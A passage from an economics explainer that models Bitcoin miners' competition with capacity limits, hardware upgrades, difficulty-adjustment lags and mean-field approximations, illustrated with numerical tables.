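c*(1 − x_i) = c_i + d · q_i,

with c* again standing for the reward per unit of computing power. With n active miners whose values of c_i add up to C, total investment S solves

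d · S² + C · S = (n − 1)Y.

The following table adds a fourth miner with a unit cost of 1.5 to the original three, whose unit costs are 0.8, 1 and 1. With d = 0.02, each unit costs a miner 0.02 more than the one before.

| | No limits, prize 100 | No limits, prize 200 | d = 0.02, prize 100 | d = 0.02, prize 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total units | 71.4 | 142.9 | 55.5 | 96.4 |
| Miner 1's share | 42.9% | 42.9% | 34.4% | 31.9% |
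| Share of miners 2 and 3, each | 28.6% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 26.9% |
| Fourth miner's share | 0% | 0% | 10.4% | 14.4% |

The fourth miner enters because capacity limits stop the cheaper miners from expanding enough to keep it out. With these limits, a larger prize changes the miners' shares as well as the total, because miner 1 reaches expensive units sooner than the fourth miner does. If the prize fell to 15, the fourth miner would leave.

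Several observations fit this version better than the basic one. Capponi and colleagues find that Bitcoin's total computing power rises less than proportionally with the reward. They also cite reports that many small mining farms closed after the 2020 halving, although fixed costs could also explain those closures.

Without capacity limits, the model allows active miners' costs to vary very little. If 20 miners are active, the least efficient can have a unit cost only about 5 per cent above the average. *Bitcoin equilibrium dynamics* (2023) cites a list of mining chips whose energy use per hash differs by a factor of ten. Without limits on the most efficient miners' capacity, the worst of these chips could stay in use only where electricity was extremely cheap.

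Capacity limits also matter for pricing, because Levy and colleagues' results depend on shares staying the same when the prize changes. In the earlier market with Q = 0.75, the withholding limit was one third, and Miner 1's share in the table is above it with the smaller prize and below it with the larger one. A block reward could therefore also protect users by reducing the largest miner's share, and each halving would weaken that protection.

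Capponi and colleagues add an earlier stage in which miners decide how much of their old hardware to replace. Inefficient miners gain most from upgrading because the best machines are available to everyone. Suppose the newest machines have a unit cost of 0.7 and the original three miners each replace half their stock, with no other costs of upgrading. Their unit costs fall from 0.8, 1 and 1 to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.85, and miner 1's share falls from 42.9 to 38.8 per cent, even without capacity limits.

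Dimitri's example of a miner driving out a rival had the opposite result because only one miner had access to the improvement. Which case is closer to reality depends on who can buy new machines. Capponi and colleagues note that the main manufacturers sell most of their machines instead of mining with them, but also that small miners report more difficulty raising money for upgrades.

### Repeated difficulty adjustment

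The basic model leaves out the lag in difficulty adjustment. *Bitcoin equilibrium dynamics* includes it by following two miners through successive difficulty periods. Extra computing power shortens the current period without changing its total reward, and makes mining harder in the next period.

Alan and Bob can illustrate this if they mine for a reward of 100 per period at a unit cost of 1. In equilibrium they run 25 units each. Suppose that Alan runs 30 units for one period and then goes back to 25, while Bob stays at 25 throughout:

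| Period | Alan's units | Length, in normal periods | Alan's reward | Alan's cost | Alan's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Expansion | 30 | 0.91 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Afterwards | 25 | 1.10 | 50 | 27.5 | 22.5 |

Alan gains 2.3 during the expansion because the period is shorter and he pays for less running time. He then loses 2.5 in the harder period that follows, so the plan costs him about 0.2 overall. Once difficulty is steady, the equilibrium is the same as in the one-period contest.

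The result holds only if Alan keeps mining Bitcoin through the harder period. Bitcoin machines can also mine other currencies that use the same hash function, and switching to them costs almost nothing. If Alan could make his usual profit of 25 on another network while Bitcoin was harder to mine, he would keep the 2.3 he had gained. The one-period model therefore describes miners who stay with one currency better than those who move between currencies.

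### Very many small miners

With thousands of miners, one can simplify the contest by assuming that each is too small to affect total computing power. Economists call this a mean-field model. Each miner takes the reward per unit, c*, as given and expands until its next unit costs that much. With the capacity limits above, it runs

q_i = (c* − c_i)/d

units and earns (c* − c_i)²/(2d). Small miners can therefore make a profit even in a crowded market, as long as their cheap capacity is limited. Without such limits, any miner with a unit cost below c* would want to expand for ever.

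The approximation is good for small miners but poor for large ones. It overstates the marginal return by about 1 per cent for a miner with a 1 per cent share and by 75 per cent for miner 1 in the original three-miner contest.

A mean-field model is also unsuitable for studying pricing power, because it assumes that no miner can become large. In the earlier market with Q = 0.95 and no block reward, even a very small miner could profit by buying half the block space and raising the price. The model excludes this strategy, and data on current shares would not reveal it either, because all the miners would be small until one of them tried it.
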